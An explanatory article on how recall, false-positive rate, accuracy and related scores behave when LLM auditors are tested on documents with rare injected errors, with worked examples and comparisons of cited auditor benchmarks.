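# Recall, false-positive rate and accuracy in testing LLM auditors when errors are rare

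## What recall, false-positive rate and accuracy measure

An LLM auditor is a large language model (LLM), working alone or with tools, that reads a piece of work and judges whether it contains an error. The work may be a contract, clinical notes, a function in a computer program or the code behind a trading strategy. Users need to know how many of the errors an auditor catches and how often it flags sound work. Both are hard to measure on documents from everyday use, because nobody knows for certain which documents contain errors, and where errors are rare even a large sample may include only a few.

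Researchers therefore tend to plant the errors themselves. They take work they believe is clean, add a known error to some pieces, and ask the auditor for one verdict on each piece. Each piece is an item, each planted error is an injected error, and a verdict that an item contains an error is a flag. Because the researchers know which items they altered, they can mark every verdict right or wrong.

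Ulesov, Smirnov and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Catch a Rigged Backtest?*, built such a test for backtests, which are simulations of how a trading strategy would have performed on past prices. Their 96 items form 48 pairs. The two items in a pair share the same strategy, dates, code style and reporting, but differ in one detail of method. In one flawed item, the planted lines compute the next period's return and trade on it, which no real trader could do. Its partner is a clean control, an error-free item that otherwise matches it. The clean controls also contain safeguards that a careful researcher would write, such as explicit trading costs, so an auditor that reacts merely to the presence of such lines will make mistakes. Clean items are necessary because an auditor that flagged everything would get full marks on a test made only of flawed ones.

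### Four outcomes and five ratios

A verdict on an item with a known answer is a true positive, false positive, true negative or false negative. "Positive" means the auditor flagged the item, and "true" means the verdict was right.

| | Auditor flags the item | Auditor passes the item |
|---|---|---|
| Item contains an error | true positive (TP) | false negative (FN) |
| Item is clean | false positive (FP) | true negative (TN) |

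Suppose an auditor reads 200 reports, 20 of which contain an injected error. It flags 15 of the 20 flawed reports and 18 of the 180 clean ones. That gives 15 true positives (TP), 5 false negatives (FN), 18 false positives (FP) and 162 true negatives (TN). Recall, false-positive rate and accuracy are calculated from these counts.

| Measure | Formula | Items in the denominator | Value here |
|---|---|---|---|
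| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | flawed items | 15/20 = 75% |
| False-positive rate (FPR) | FP / (FP + TN) | clean items | 18/180 = 10% |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / (TP + FN + FP + TN) | all items | 177/200 = 88.5% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | flagged items | 15/33 = 45% |
| Prevalence | (TP + FN) / (TP + FN + FP + TN) | all items | 20/200 = 10% |

Recall is calculated only from the flawed reports, and the false-positive rate only from the clean ones. Recall would therefore stay at 75% even if the auditor flagged every clean report, and the false-positive rate would stay at 10% even if it missed every error. Accuracy combines the two groups, and here 162 of the 177 correct verdicts are on clean reports, so the 88.5% mostly reflects how the auditor handles those. This is why Google, in its machine-learning course, advises against using accuracy when one class far outnumbers the other.

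The false-positive rate is different from the share of flags that are wrong, though people often confuse the two. The auditor wrongly flagged 18 of the 180 clean reports, so its false-positive rate is 10%. But it flagged only 33 reports in total, so 55% of its flags are false alarms. Most of an auditor's flags can therefore be wrong even when its false-positive rate seems low.

Doctors have long used the same ratios for diagnostic tests. They call recall sensitivity, one minus the false-positive rate specificity, and precision positive predictive value. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* describes sensitivity and specificity as generally stable for a given test, whereas predictive values shift with how common the disease is. If the auditor above kept its recall and false-positive rate but read 100 flawed and 100 clean reports, it would flag 75 of the flawed reports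 and 10 of the clean ones, and its precision would be 88% instead of 45%. Precision measured on a half-flawed test set therefore won't hold in a workplace where errors are rare. Trevethan (2017), in *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values*, says that sensitivity and specificity are suited to describing a test against a reference standard, while predictive values are more informative in actual screening.

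### The unit of judgement

All of these ratios count items, so researchers first have to decide what an item is. Suppose that each of the 200 reports has 50 lines, that each injected error sits on one line, that each flag points at one line and that the 15 correct flags point at the right ones. With the line as the unit, there are 10,000 items, of which 20 are flawed. Recall is still 15/20 and precision is still 15/33, but the false-positive rate drops from 10% to 18/9,980, or 0.18%, and accuracy rises from 88.5% to 99.8%. These two figures improve even though the auditor's flags are the same, because the extra items are nearly all lines that it was never likely to flag, and each counts as a correct verdict.

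Published false-positive rates also depend on the unit counted. *A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint* (Fukui, 2026) tested ten model configurations on four long documents, each with four planted contradictions between distant sections, and on clean versions with the contradictions removed. Each configuration split the text among several copies of its model. Every review of a clean document was scored in four slots, one for each contradiction in the flawed version. For Claude Opus 4.7 with extended reasoning, 6 of the 24 reviews of clean documents contained a false alarm, a rate of 25%. Counted by slot, the same reviews gave 9 false alarms in 96, or 9.4%. The paper's main results table prints the 9.4% in a column headed with the number of reviews, 24, which a reader could easily mistake for the denominator.

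The unit of counting also affects statistical significance. Fukui compared the false alarms of the earliest and latest Anthropic models in the study and found a significant difference by slot (p = 0.018) but not by review (p = 0.097). Fukui attributes this to the information lost when four slots are combined into one review. Information is lost, but the four slots all come from one report and are hardly independent, so the slot-level p-value probably overstates the evidence.

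The false-positive rate is higher for a larger unit when one false flag is enough to mark the whole unit. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested two commercial detectors of machine-written text on essays that applicants had submitted before ChatGPT existed, where any detection is presumably a false alarm. The rates were higher per applicant than per essay because each applicant had submitted several essays. If a detector wrongly flags each essay with probability *f*, independently of the others, an applicant with *k* essays has a chance of 1 − (1 − *f*)^*k* of at least one false flag. At a rate of 1% per essay, an applicant with four essays has about a 4% chance of being wrongly flagged.

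Sometimes a study measures recall in two units. *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting* (2025), which concerns errors in medical texts, reports one recall for detecting that a text contains an error and another for finding the sentence with the error. Its false-positive rate is the share of error-free sentences that the model flags. This rate should be read with the sentence-level recall, and is of little use for estimating how many error-free texts the model would flag.

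### Auditors that return a list

Many auditors read a document and return any number of findings, rather than giving a yes or no on each item. A finding that matches a known error is a true positive, a finding that matches no known error is a false positive, and a known error that no finding matches is a false negative. True negatives have no natural count, because there is no fixed number of things the auditor could have flagged but did not. The false-positive rate and accuracy depend on that count, so they are undefined, but recall and precision can still be calculated because neither uses it.

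*Cross-Context Review* (2026), for example, tested whether a model reviews work better in a session separate from the one that produced it. Reviewers examined 30 artifacts with about five known errors each, and a scoring function matched findings to errors by line position (within five lines), shared keywords and type of error. On average, a review in the separate-session condition contained 4.5 findings, of which 1.4 matched a known error and 3.1 did not, and it missed 3.6 errors. The paper reports precision (31.5%), recall (27.1%) and F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which equals 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN). In such a design, the results depend heavily on the matching rule, because a finding that describes a real error too loosely to pass the rule counts as a false positive and, unless another finding matches that error, also leaves a false negative.

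One remedy is to count each document as one item and treat it as flagged if the auditor returns any finding. *Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation* (Xue, 2026) allows a comparison between this method and scoring each finding separately. Two models checked logs of automated trading and tool use against stated rules and returned one finding for each rule they classified as broken. Of the 300 logs, 100 had no defect, 100 had one and 100 had two.

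| | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GLM-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Defect-free logs with at least one finding | 98/100 | 45/100 |
| Share of all findings that were correct (precision) | 14.9% | 19.9% |
| Two-defect logs with both defects reported | 78/100 | 23/100 |
| Logs with exactly the right set of findings | 29/300 | 108/300 |

If each log counts as one item, DeepSeek-V4-Pro has a false-positive rate of 98%. It also reported both defects more than three times as often as GLM-5. The last row is the closest to a measure of accuracy, but it is strict, because one superfluous finding makes an otherwise correct answer count as wrong. Xue's answer key lists each violation as a pair of a step and a rule, so one could also count every such pair as an item. That would supply many true negatives, but most of them would be as easy as the clean lines in the 200 reports.

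A response that does not parse fits none of the four outcomes, so Xue also had to decide how to count it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro returned findings on 98 of the 100 defect-free logs, a valid empty list on one and a malformed response on the other. Xue did not count the malformed response as a correct pass.

Radiologists faced the same problem earlier, with readers and software that can mark any number of suspicious spots on a scan. *MP2RAGE vs. MPRAGE surface-based morphometry in focal epilepsy* reports two figures for false marks. The "false positive fraction" is the share of healthy control subjects with any false mark, and the "false positive rate" is the average number of false marks per control subject. This average has no upper limit, as *EXTRACOLONIC FINDINGS* notes of a similar count, so a "rate" of 3 is possible. For an auditor that returns a list, the fraction measures how many sound documents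 are held up, and the rate indicates how much reading each one requires.

Even a very good document-level false-positive rate can miss false findings. In *What Counts as a Mistake?* (2026), language models annotated slips and repetitions in transcripts of people reciting the Quran from memory. Of the 348 units, 233 were clean. A run with GPT-6 Astra marked none of the clean units as containing a mistake, so its false-positive rate by unit was zero, but 23 of the 172 events it reported were false. Most false events in these runs were supposed substitution mistakes, so they must have been in units that had something real to mark, which a rate computed on clean units leaves out.

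### Which class is "positive"

For an auditor, it is natural to treat an error as the positive class, as Ulesov and colleagues, Fukui and Xue all do. A false positive is then a correct answer flagged as an error. Work on verification often treats a correct answer as the positive class, because that is what the system is looking for, so a false positive there is a wrong answer that the system accepts.

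Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, had GPT-4 write plans for Blocksworld, a textbook puzzle about stacking blocks, and then had GPT-4 check them. If the checker rejected a plan, GPT-4 tried again, for up to 15 rounds. A conventional program determined whether the final plan for each of 100 puzzles was valid. The checker approved 54 of the 55 valid plans and 38 of the 45 invalid ones, so it let most errors through and almost never objected to a valid plan. With "plan is valid" as the positive class, its true-positive rate is 54/55 and its false-positive rate is 38/45. A reader who assumes that errors are the positive class would misread these rates as describing an auditor that catches almost every error and raises false alarms on most valid plans.

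| Published name, with "valid" as positive | Value | Meaning with errors as positive |
|---|---|---|
| True-positive rate | 54/55 (98%) | one minus the FPR |
| False-positive rate | 38/45 (84%) | one minus recall |
| True-negative rate | 7/45 (16%) | recall |
| False-negative rate | 1/55 (2%) | FPR |
| Accuracy | 61/100 (61%) | accuracy |

Accuracy is the same either way because it counts correct verdicts of both kinds. Precision is 59% for approvals (54 of 92 were right) and 88% for rejections (7 of 8). These counts help illustrate the terms, but they are weak evidence about auditors, even about GPT-4 at the time. The loop stopped as soon as the checker approved a plan, after 3.48 rounds on average, so most of its rejections were of earlier drafts and are not in the table.

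The reversed convention is still in use. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) gave models a requirement and a piece of code and asked whether the code satisfied the requirement. They report a false-positive rate of 2.44% and a false-negative rate of 26.2% for GPT-4o with the simplest prompt on a set of short programming tasks. Correct code is their positive class, so GPT-4o caught 97.6% of the buggy programs and wrongly rejected 26.2% of the good ones, which for an auditor is a recall of 97.6% and an FPR of 26.2%. Likewise, the true-negative rate in *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) is the share of deliberately falsified definitions that a model recognised as false, which for an auditor is recall.

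## How accuracy can rise while recall falls

An auditor can catch fewer errors and still become more accurate, because accuracy is an average of its results on flawed items and on clean ones, weighted by each group's share of the items.

Write *p* for the prevalence. Out of *N* items, *pN* contain an error, and the auditor correctly flags *pN* × recall of them. It also correctly passes (1 − *p*)*N* × (1 − FPR) of the clean items. Adding the two and dividing by *N* gives

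accuracy = *p* × recall + (1 − *p*) × (1 − FPR)

For the auditor that read 200 reports, this gives 0.1 × 75% + 0.9 × 90% = 88.5%, which matches the figure from counting correct verdicts. *Selecting a classification performance measure* (Hand, Christen and Ziyad, 2024) and *Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) both present accuracy in this standard form.

Accuracy must therefore lie between recall and one minus the FPR. If a paper reports an accuracy outside that range, its figures can't all come from the same set of verdicts. Baygin and colleagues also rearrange the formula to recover the prevalence of a test set from the other three figures:

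*p* = (accuracy − (1 − FPR)) / (recall − (1 − FPR))

This calculation is useful when a paper doesn't state how many of its items were flawed. It fails when recall and one minus the FPR are nearly equal, because rounding in the published figures then causes large errors in the result.

Now suppose that someone changes the auditor, and its recall falls by *r* while its FPR falls by *f*. Accuracy loses *p* × *r* on the flawed items and gains (1 − *p*) × *f* on the clean ones, so it rises whenever

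*f* > *r* × *p* / (1 − *p*)

The factor *p* / (1 − *p*) is the odds that an item is flawed. If half the items are flawed, it equals 1, and accuracy rises only if the FPR falls by more than recall does. If 1% are flawed, it equals 1/99, so a one-point cut in the FPR makes up for a loss of up to 99 points of recall. In a set of 10,000 items with that error rate, cutting the FPR by one point means 99 fewer clean items are wrongly flagged, while losing one point of recall means one more flawed item is missed.

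### Two auditors and a baseline

In this example, two auditors each read the same 10,000 items, 100 of which contain an error. Auditor A has a recall of 90% and an FPR of 10%. Auditor B flags far fewer items, with a recall of 40% and an FPR of 2%. The last column shows the never-flag baseline, which passes every item.

| | Auditor A | Auditor B | Never-flag baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors caught (TP) | 90 | 40 | 0 |
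| Errors missed (FN) | 10 | 60 | 100 |
| Clean items flagged (FP) | 990 | 198 | 0 |
| Clean items passed (TN) | 8,910 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Accuracy | 90.0% | 97.4% | 99.0% |
| Precision | 8.3% | 16.8% | undefined |

B's recall is 50 points lower than A's, and its FPR is 8 points lower. By the condition above, an FPR about half a point lower would have been enough to give B the higher accuracy. B misses 50 more errors than A but raises 792 fewer false alarms, so it gets 742 more verdicts right.

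The baseline has the highest accuracy of the three even though it catches no errors, which is known as the accuracy paradox. Baygin and colleagues give a similar example with the same prevalence, in which a screening model catches 80 of 100 positive cases and wrongly flags 495 of 9,900 negative ones. The model's accuracy is 94.9%, compared with 99.0% for a rule that never flags anything.

An auditor beats the baseline on accuracy if and only if it has more true positives than false positives, which means its precision must be above 50%. This is because each true positive gives the auditor one more correct verdict than the baseline, and each false positive gives it one fewer. At a prevalence of 1%, even an auditor that caught every error would need an FPR below about 1.01% to beat the baseline.

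The paradox matters partly because many people rely on accuracy. Hand and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of studies of classification rules in which about 97% of the reported results were error rates, and the error rate is one minus accuracy.

How A and B compare depends on prevalence, the share of items that are flawed. In the next table, only prevalence changes, while their recall and FPR stay fixed.

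| Prevalence | Accuracy of A | Accuracy of B | Accuracy of never-flag baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90.0% | 69.0% | 50.0% |
| 20% | 90.0% | 86.4% | 80.0% |
| 13.8% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 86.2% |
| 10% | 90.0% | 92.2% | 90.0% |
| 1% | 90.0% | 97.4% | 99.0% |
| 0.1% | 90.0% | 97.9% | 99.9% |

A's accuracy is 90% at every prevalence, because its recall and one minus its FPR are both 90%. B is more accurate than A when prevalence is below about 13.8%, and the baseline is more accurate than B below about 4.8%. When a test pairs every flawed item with a clean control, as Ulesov and colleagues did with their backtests, half the items are flawed, and A would be 21 points more accurate than B. But a firm that ran both auditors on its own documents, 1% of them flawed, would find B about 7 points more accurate, even if both auditors kept the same recall and FPR.

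### Discrimination and threshold

B flags items less readily than A, but it may or may not be worse at separating flawed items from clean ones. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect faint or rare targets, treats readiness to flag and ability to separate as different properties.

Suppose an auditor finds some amount of evidence for an error in each item, usually more in flawed items than in clean ones. In the simplest model, the evidence follows one bell curve for clean items and another of the same width for flawed items. The distance between the curves' centres, in standard deviations, is d-prime (*d′*), which measures discrimination. The auditor flags any item whose evidence exceeds a threshold *t*. Researchers usually report the threshold as a criterion *c*, its distance above the midpoint between the two curves. A criterion of zero means that the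 auditor is unbiased, and a positive one means that it is biased against flagging.

If the curve for clean items is centred on zero, then

recall = Φ(*d′* − *t*) and FPR = Φ(−*t*)

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. Both properties can then be worked out from recall and the FPR, using the inverse of Φ, usually written *z*:

*d′* = *z*(recall) − *z*(FPR) and *c* = −½ [*z*(recall) + *z*(FPR)]

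A has a *d′* of 2.56 and a criterion of 0. B has a *d′* of 1.80 and a criterion of 1.15, so it discriminates less well than A and also flags less readily. If A's threshold were raised until its FPR was also 2%, A would still catch 69% of the errors under the model, compared with B's 40%. B nevertheless has higher accuracy at a prevalence of 1% because its threshold is higher.

The model also gives the threshold that maximises accuracy. Raising the threshold a little removes some false alarms and some correct flags, and accuracy improves as long as more of the removed flags were false. The best threshold is therefore the point at which an item is equally likely to be clean or flawed:

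*t* = *d′*/2 + ln((1 − *p*)/*p*) / *d′*

The second term is zero when half the items are flawed and grows as errors become rarer. The results below are for an auditor with a *d′* of 2.

| Prevalence | Best threshold for accuracy | Recall | FPR | Accuracy | Never-flag baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 84% | 16% | 84.1% | 50% |
| 10% | 2.10 | 46% | 1.8% | 93.0% | 90% |
| 1% | 3.30 | 10% | 0.05% | 99.05% | 99% |
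| 0.1% | 4.45 | 0.7% | 0.0004% | 99.9003% | 99.9% |

With the most accurate threshold for a prevalence of 1%, this auditor finds about 10 of the 100 errors in 10,000 items, and its accuracy is only 0.05 points above the baseline. With the threshold that was best for the half-flawed set, it would find 84 of them, but its accuracy would fall to 84%. Better discrimination reduces the problem, but even with a *d′* of 3, recall at the most accurate threshold is only 49% at this prevalence. With a *d′* of 4, it is 80%.

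Developers who train or tune an auditor for accuracy on data where errors are rare are therefore rewarding it for not flagging errors. The same happens with simpler classifiers such as decision trees. *Learning When Training Data are Costly* (2011) describes accuracy as heavily biased towards the majority class, and notes that it sometimes leads to classifiers that never predict the minority class. This can happen even when the minority class is common. Hand and colleagues imagine a disease test in which every patient has a 45% to 49% chance of being sick, whatever their measurements. Declaring everyone healthy then gives the best possible accuracy but finds none of the sick patients.

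Human inspectors shift in the same direction when targets become rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searching images for a target missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when 1% did. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. People missed more targets at low prevalence mainly because they wanted more evidence before reporting one. Their criterion was 1.80 standard deviations higher, whereas the difference in *d′* was only 0.13 and not statistically significant.

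The shift was about 0.97 standard deviations larger in studies that told people after every trial whether they had been right. When targets are rare, most of this feedback confirms that a "no" was correct, and Caruso and colleagues think that this strengthens the habit of answering "no". The size of the shift is uncertain, because smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which may be a sign of publication bias, and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data. These were also studies of people, so training a language model on accuracy may not have the same effect. In a language model, a change of prompt may be enough to move the threshold.

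A high threshold can be reasonable. *Optimal Decision Theory for Diagnostic Testing* (2022), written about antibody tests, argues that sensitivity and specificity may reasonably change with prevalence if this makes the test more accurate overall. If a missed error and a false alarm did equal harm, the auditor above would be right to let 90 of the 100 errors through. *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers* (2025) makes a similar point by comparing a classifier that always answers "negative", with an accuracy of 80%, to one that catches 15 of 20 positives, with an accuracy of 65%. The second is better when misses do sufficiently more harm than false alarms. The paper attributes the failure of accuracy to this difference in harm and does not consider it wrong in itself to always predict the majority class.

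### Expected cost

It is possible to put these costs into the score directly. Ferrer (2022), in *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics*, recommends expected cost, a measure from decision theory. Someone first assigns a cost to every combination of truth and verdict, and the score is the average cost per item. If correct verdicts cost nothing, a false alarm costs 1 and a miss costs *k*, then

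expected cost = *k* × *p* × (1 − recall) + (1 − *p*) × FPR

If a miss counts as *k* false alarms, A's errors on the 10,000 items total 10*k* + 990 and B's total 60*k* + 198. A's total is lower when 50*k* exceeds 792, which means a miss is more than about 16 times as bad as a false alarm. If a reviewer needs ten minutes to dismiss a false alarm, A is the better choice when a missed error does more damage than losing about 2 hours and 40 minutes of the reviewer's time.

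| Cost of one miss, in false alarms | Cheapest option at 1% prevalence |
|---|---|
| Less than about 5 | Flag nothing |
| About 5 to 16 | Auditor B |
| About 16 to 891 | Auditor A |
| More than 891 | Flag everything |

The crossing at 16 false alarms and the earlier one at a prevalence of 13.8% come from the same condition. A has the lower cost whenever *k* × *p* / (1 − *p*) exceeds 0.16, which is the 8-point gap in FPR divided by the 50-point gap in recall. This requires a prevalence above 13.8% if the costs are equal, or *k* above 15.84 if the prevalence is 1%. Ferrer shows that the ranking of any two classifiers depends on prevalence and costs only through this product. The ranking therefore stays the same if the odds of an error fall tenfold and each miss costs ten times as much.

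Accuracy gives a missed error the same weight as a false alarm (*k* = 1). Balanced accuracy, the average of recall and one minus the FPR, weights each mistake in inverse proportion to how common its class is, so at a prevalence of 1% a missed error counts 99 times as much as a false alarm (*k* = 99). Neither weight is based on an estimate of the harm a missed error would do.

Because an expected cost is hard to interpret by itself, Ferrer divides it by the expected cost of flagging nothing or of flagging everything, whichever is lower. A result above 1 means users would do better without the system. With *k* = 20, A scores 0.60 and B scores 0.70, so both are worth using. With *k* = 1, A scores 10 and B scores 2.6.

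Baygin and colleagues show how much the choice of score can matter when tuning a single classifier. They simulated 2,000 test cases, 10% of them positive, and applied five thresholds chosen on a separate validation set. They weighted a miss 20 times as heavily as a false alarm. The accuracy column below is calculated from their other figures.

| How they chose the threshold | Recall | FPR | Accuracy | F1 | Cost per 1,000 cases |
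|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest F1 | 78% | 3.7% | 94% | 0.738 | 473.5 |
| Default of 0.5 | 82% | 6.0% | 93% | 0.695 | 414.0 |
| Highest Youden's J | 89% | 9.8% | 90% | 0.643 | 308.0 |
| Lowest cost | 92% | 13.3% | 87% | 0.591 | 279.5 |
| Recall of at least 95% | 95% | 19.3% | 82% | 0.515 | 274.0 |

Here the most accurate threshold has the highest cost, and the least accurate has the lowest. F1 ranks the thresholds in the same order as accuracy. The reversal depends on the cost ratio and on these particular simulated scores, so it isn't a general rule. The threshold with the lowest cost on the validation set had a slightly higher cost on the test set than the one chosen to target 95% recall, so tuning for cost doesn't guarantee the lowest cost on new data.

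### F1, balanced accuracy, Youden's J and the Matthews coefficient

Researchers often want a single score that doesn't require them to weigh missed errors against false alarms. The most common scores of this kind rank auditors A and B differently at a prevalence of 1%.

| Score | Auditor A | Auditor B | Never-flag baseline | Higher-scoring auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.900 | 0.974 | 0.990 | B |
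| F1 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0 | B |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.50 | A |
| Youden's J | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0 | A |
| Matthews coefficient | 0.256 | 0.248 | undefined | A, narrowly |

F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, comes from information retrieval. It ignores true negatives because a search engine shouldn't get credit for each of the vast number of irrelevant documents it passes over. In one of Baygin and colleagues' examples, F1 stays at 0.90 while true negatives rise from 0 to 10,000. Ignoring true negatives makes F1 usable for auditors that return a list of findings. F1 also gives the never-flag baseline a score of zero, which is an improvement on accuracy. But it still changes with prevalence, because rarer errors mean more false positives for each true one. A would have the higher F1 if more than about 4.2% of items were flawed.

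Ferrer objects that F1 rewards auditors for flagging more items. One minus F1 equals the number of mistakes divided by the sum of the flawed items and the flagged items, so if two auditors make equally many mistakes on the same test, the one that flags more items gets the higher F1. Suppose a test has 100 flawed items. An auditor that misses 40 and raises 10 false alarms has an F1 of 0.71, and one that misses 10 and raises 40 false alarms has an F1 of 0.78. Many users would prefer the second auditor, but Ferrer thinks they should then express that preference by giving misses more weight, instead of rewarding flags themselves.

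Youden's J is recall minus the FPR. Peirce introduced it in 1884 and Youden in 1950, and Brodersen and colleagues made the case for balanced accuracy in 2010, according to *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy* (Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman, 2021). J is twice the balanced accuracy minus one, so the two always rank auditors in the same order. Neither changes with prevalence as long as recall and the FPR stay the same. An auditor that flags at random has a J of zero, however often it flags. Chicco and colleagues illustrate this with students who copy some answers to a yes/no exam and guess the rest. A student who copies a quarter of the answers can expect a J of 0.25, whatever proportion of the correct answers is "yes".

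J and balanced accuracy can be high even when almost every flag is false. Chicco and colleagues give an example that, with the two classes swapped, amounts to running auditor A on 100,010 items, of which only 10 are flawed. It catches 9 of them and wrongly flags 10,000 clean items. Its balanced accuracy is 90%, but less than 0.1% of its flags are correct. Chicco and colleagues call balanced accuracy clearly misleading in this case and prefer the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0.027.

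The Matthews coefficient is the ordinary Pearson correlation between truth and verdict, with flawed and flagged items coded as 1 and the others as 0. Chicco and colleagues show that it can also be written as

Matthews coefficient = J × √( *p*(1 − *p*) / *q*(1 − *q*) )

where *q* is the share of items that the auditor flags. At a prevalence of 1%, A flags 10.8% of the items and B flags 2.4%. The square root is 0.32 for A and 0.65 for B, which nearly cancels A's large lead on J. A's remaining lead is too small to settle anything, and it disappears if prevalence drops below about 0.32%.

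An earlier paper, *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score* (Chicco and Jurman, 2020), argued that accuracy and F1 can be inflated on imbalanced data, while the Matthews coefficient is high only if the classifier does well on all four outcomes. The later paper extends the argument to balanced accuracy. A high Matthews coefficient guarantees that recall, specificity, precision and the share of passed items that are clean are all high, and none of the other scores in the table guarantees as much. The coefficient therefore suits someone who cares equally about all four. But a low value is harder to interpret, because the cause may be poor discrimination or just rare errors.

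Chicco and colleagues also concede that researchers shouldn't use the coefficient to compare results from test sets with different prevalences. In their example, a classifier with 70% recall and 70% specificity has a coefficient of 0.4 on a dataset that is half positive. A better classifier, with 80% for both, has a coefficient of only 0.3 because just 5% of the cases in its dataset are positive. They recommend J for such comparisons.

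### The dispute over which score to use

*Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (2024) recommends expected cost for all classification tasks and advises against the Matthews coefficient and the F-scores. *Does the evaluation stand up to evaluation?* (2023) starts from the utility of each outcome and accepts accuracy as a valid special case, but rejects both the Matthews coefficient and balanced accuracy. Its disagreement with Ferrer, who derives balanced accuracy from expected cost, is smaller than it looks. On any one test set, balanced accuracy does assign a fixed cost to each kind of mistake, but adding clean items changes those costs, even though the harm done by a missed error presumably stays the same.

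Hand and colleagues don't think any score is best in general. They think that whether it is a defect for a measure to ignore true negatives or depend on prevalence depends on what the user wants to know. They say a common mistake is using a measure designed for one application in another, and they give F1 as an example. They also argue that for most problems one kind of error is more serious than the other, which counts against accuracy as a default.

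For auditors of rare errors, the case for expected cost is the strongest of these whenever someone can give even a rough value for *k*. Choosing between A and B at 1% prevalence only requires judging whether a miss is worse than 16 false alarms, and a user may be sure of that without knowing exactly how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. But a hospital and a software team might reasonably choose very different values of *k*, and a researcher who publishes a single expected cost has chosen one value for both.

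Publishing recall, the FPR and the test set's prevalence avoids this, because readers can then calculate any of these scores for their own costs and prevalence. Accuracy alone isn't enough, because at a prevalence of 1%, an auditor with 90% accuracy could catch every error and wrongly flag 10.1% of clean items, or catch no errors and wrongly flag 9.1%.

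## Tests that pair injected errors with clean items

Researchers measure the false-positive rate on clean items, so the result depends on which clean items they choose. Suppose the flawed items in a test are long, untidy programs and the clean ones are short textbook examples. An auditor that flags every long program will have perfect recall and no false positives without finding any errors. Matched clean controls prevent this because the two programs in a pair differ only in the error, so the same auditor would flag both or neither.

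### Shortcuts that matched controls expose

An auditor may have several shortcuts to the right verdict, and one clean control can't expose them all. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested auditors on a single kind of error, citing a technical standard that has been replaced by another. They took 48 such replacements from the index of internet standards and wrote one flawed answer and three correct ones for each.

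| What the answer cites | Correct verdict | Shortcut it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| The old standard, after its replacement | flag | |
| The new standard, on the same date | pass | flagging every answer |
| The old standard, on a date before the replacement existed | pass | flagging every old standard, whatever the date |
| An older standard that a newer one updated but did not replace | pass | flagging any standard that has a newer neighbour |

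In a pilot, one open model flagged almost every citation of an old standard regardless of the date. Judged by recall alone, it would have looked like an excellent auditor. The four models in the main experiment passed nearly all the answers with earlier dates. When they had the texts of both standards but no record of replacements, they flagged replaced standards much more often than updated ones. But every updated standard they flagged had almost the same title as its update, so the models may partly have been reacting to the similar titles.

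Even these controls were imperfectly matched. A new standard usually repeats much of the abstract of the one it replaces, whereas an update doesn't, so an auditor could have told many replacements from updates by comparing the wording of the abstracts. Shah and colleagues noticed this only after running the test. They counted an error as caught only if the auditor gave the replacement as its reason, since a flag for another reason doesn't show that the auditor found the error.

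Security researchers can often get matched pairs without injecting errors, by taking a function with a known vulnerability and its fixed version. Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, gave 68 models 1,000 such pairs, one function at a time. The table shows recall and FPR for four of the models, calculated from the pair results.

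| | GPT-5.2 | Grok 4.3 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Qwen3-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both verdicts right | 11.1% | 25.4% | 17.7% | 10.2% |
| Both functions flagged | 81.9% | 53.0% | 53.3% | 41.1% |
| Both functions passed | 5.1% | 17.9% | 27.1% | 45.3% |
| Both verdicts wrong | 1.9% | 3.7% | 1.9% | 3.4% |
| Recall | 93.0% | 78.4% | 71.0% | 51.3% |
| FPR | 83.8% | 56.7% | 55.2% | 44.5% |
| F1 | 0.672 | 0.667 | 0.628 | 0.524 |

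GPT-5.2 has the highest recall and F1 of the four, but it got both functions right in only 11% of pairs. In most pairs where it flagged the faulty function, it also flagged the repaired one. Cichoń and Dmitruk found the same pattern with seven models on six sets of pairs. Across the 42 combinations of model and set, F1 had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the share of pairs in which the model flagged both functions, but only 0.16 with the share in which it got both right.

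The share of pairs with two right verdicts also needs a baseline. A model that flags each function at random with probability *q* gets both right in *q*(1 − *q*) of the pairs and both wrong equally often. At *q* = 0.5, it gets both right in 25% of pairs, and 65 of the 68 models scored lower than that. Cichoń and Dmitruk therefore subtract the share with both verdicts wrong from the share with both right, which gives random flagging a score of zero. Pairs in which a model flagged both functions add equally to recall and to the FPR, so this difference equals recall minus the FPR, or Youden's J. It is 21.7 points for Grok 4.3 and 9.2 for GPT-5.2. For 37 of the 68 models, it was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

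Cichoń and Dmitruk advise against publishing any function-level score on its own. Their results support this better for F1 than for accuracy. When half the functions are vulnerable, accuracy ranks models in the same order as J, and would have put GPT-5.2 (55%) below Grok 4.3 (61%). But seeing how a model reaches such a score requires comparing its verdicts within pairs. For 64 of the 68 models, the two functions in a pair received the same verdict significantly more often than if the verdicts were independent. The verdicts therefore depended heavily on the code that the two functions share, and the repair often didn't change them.

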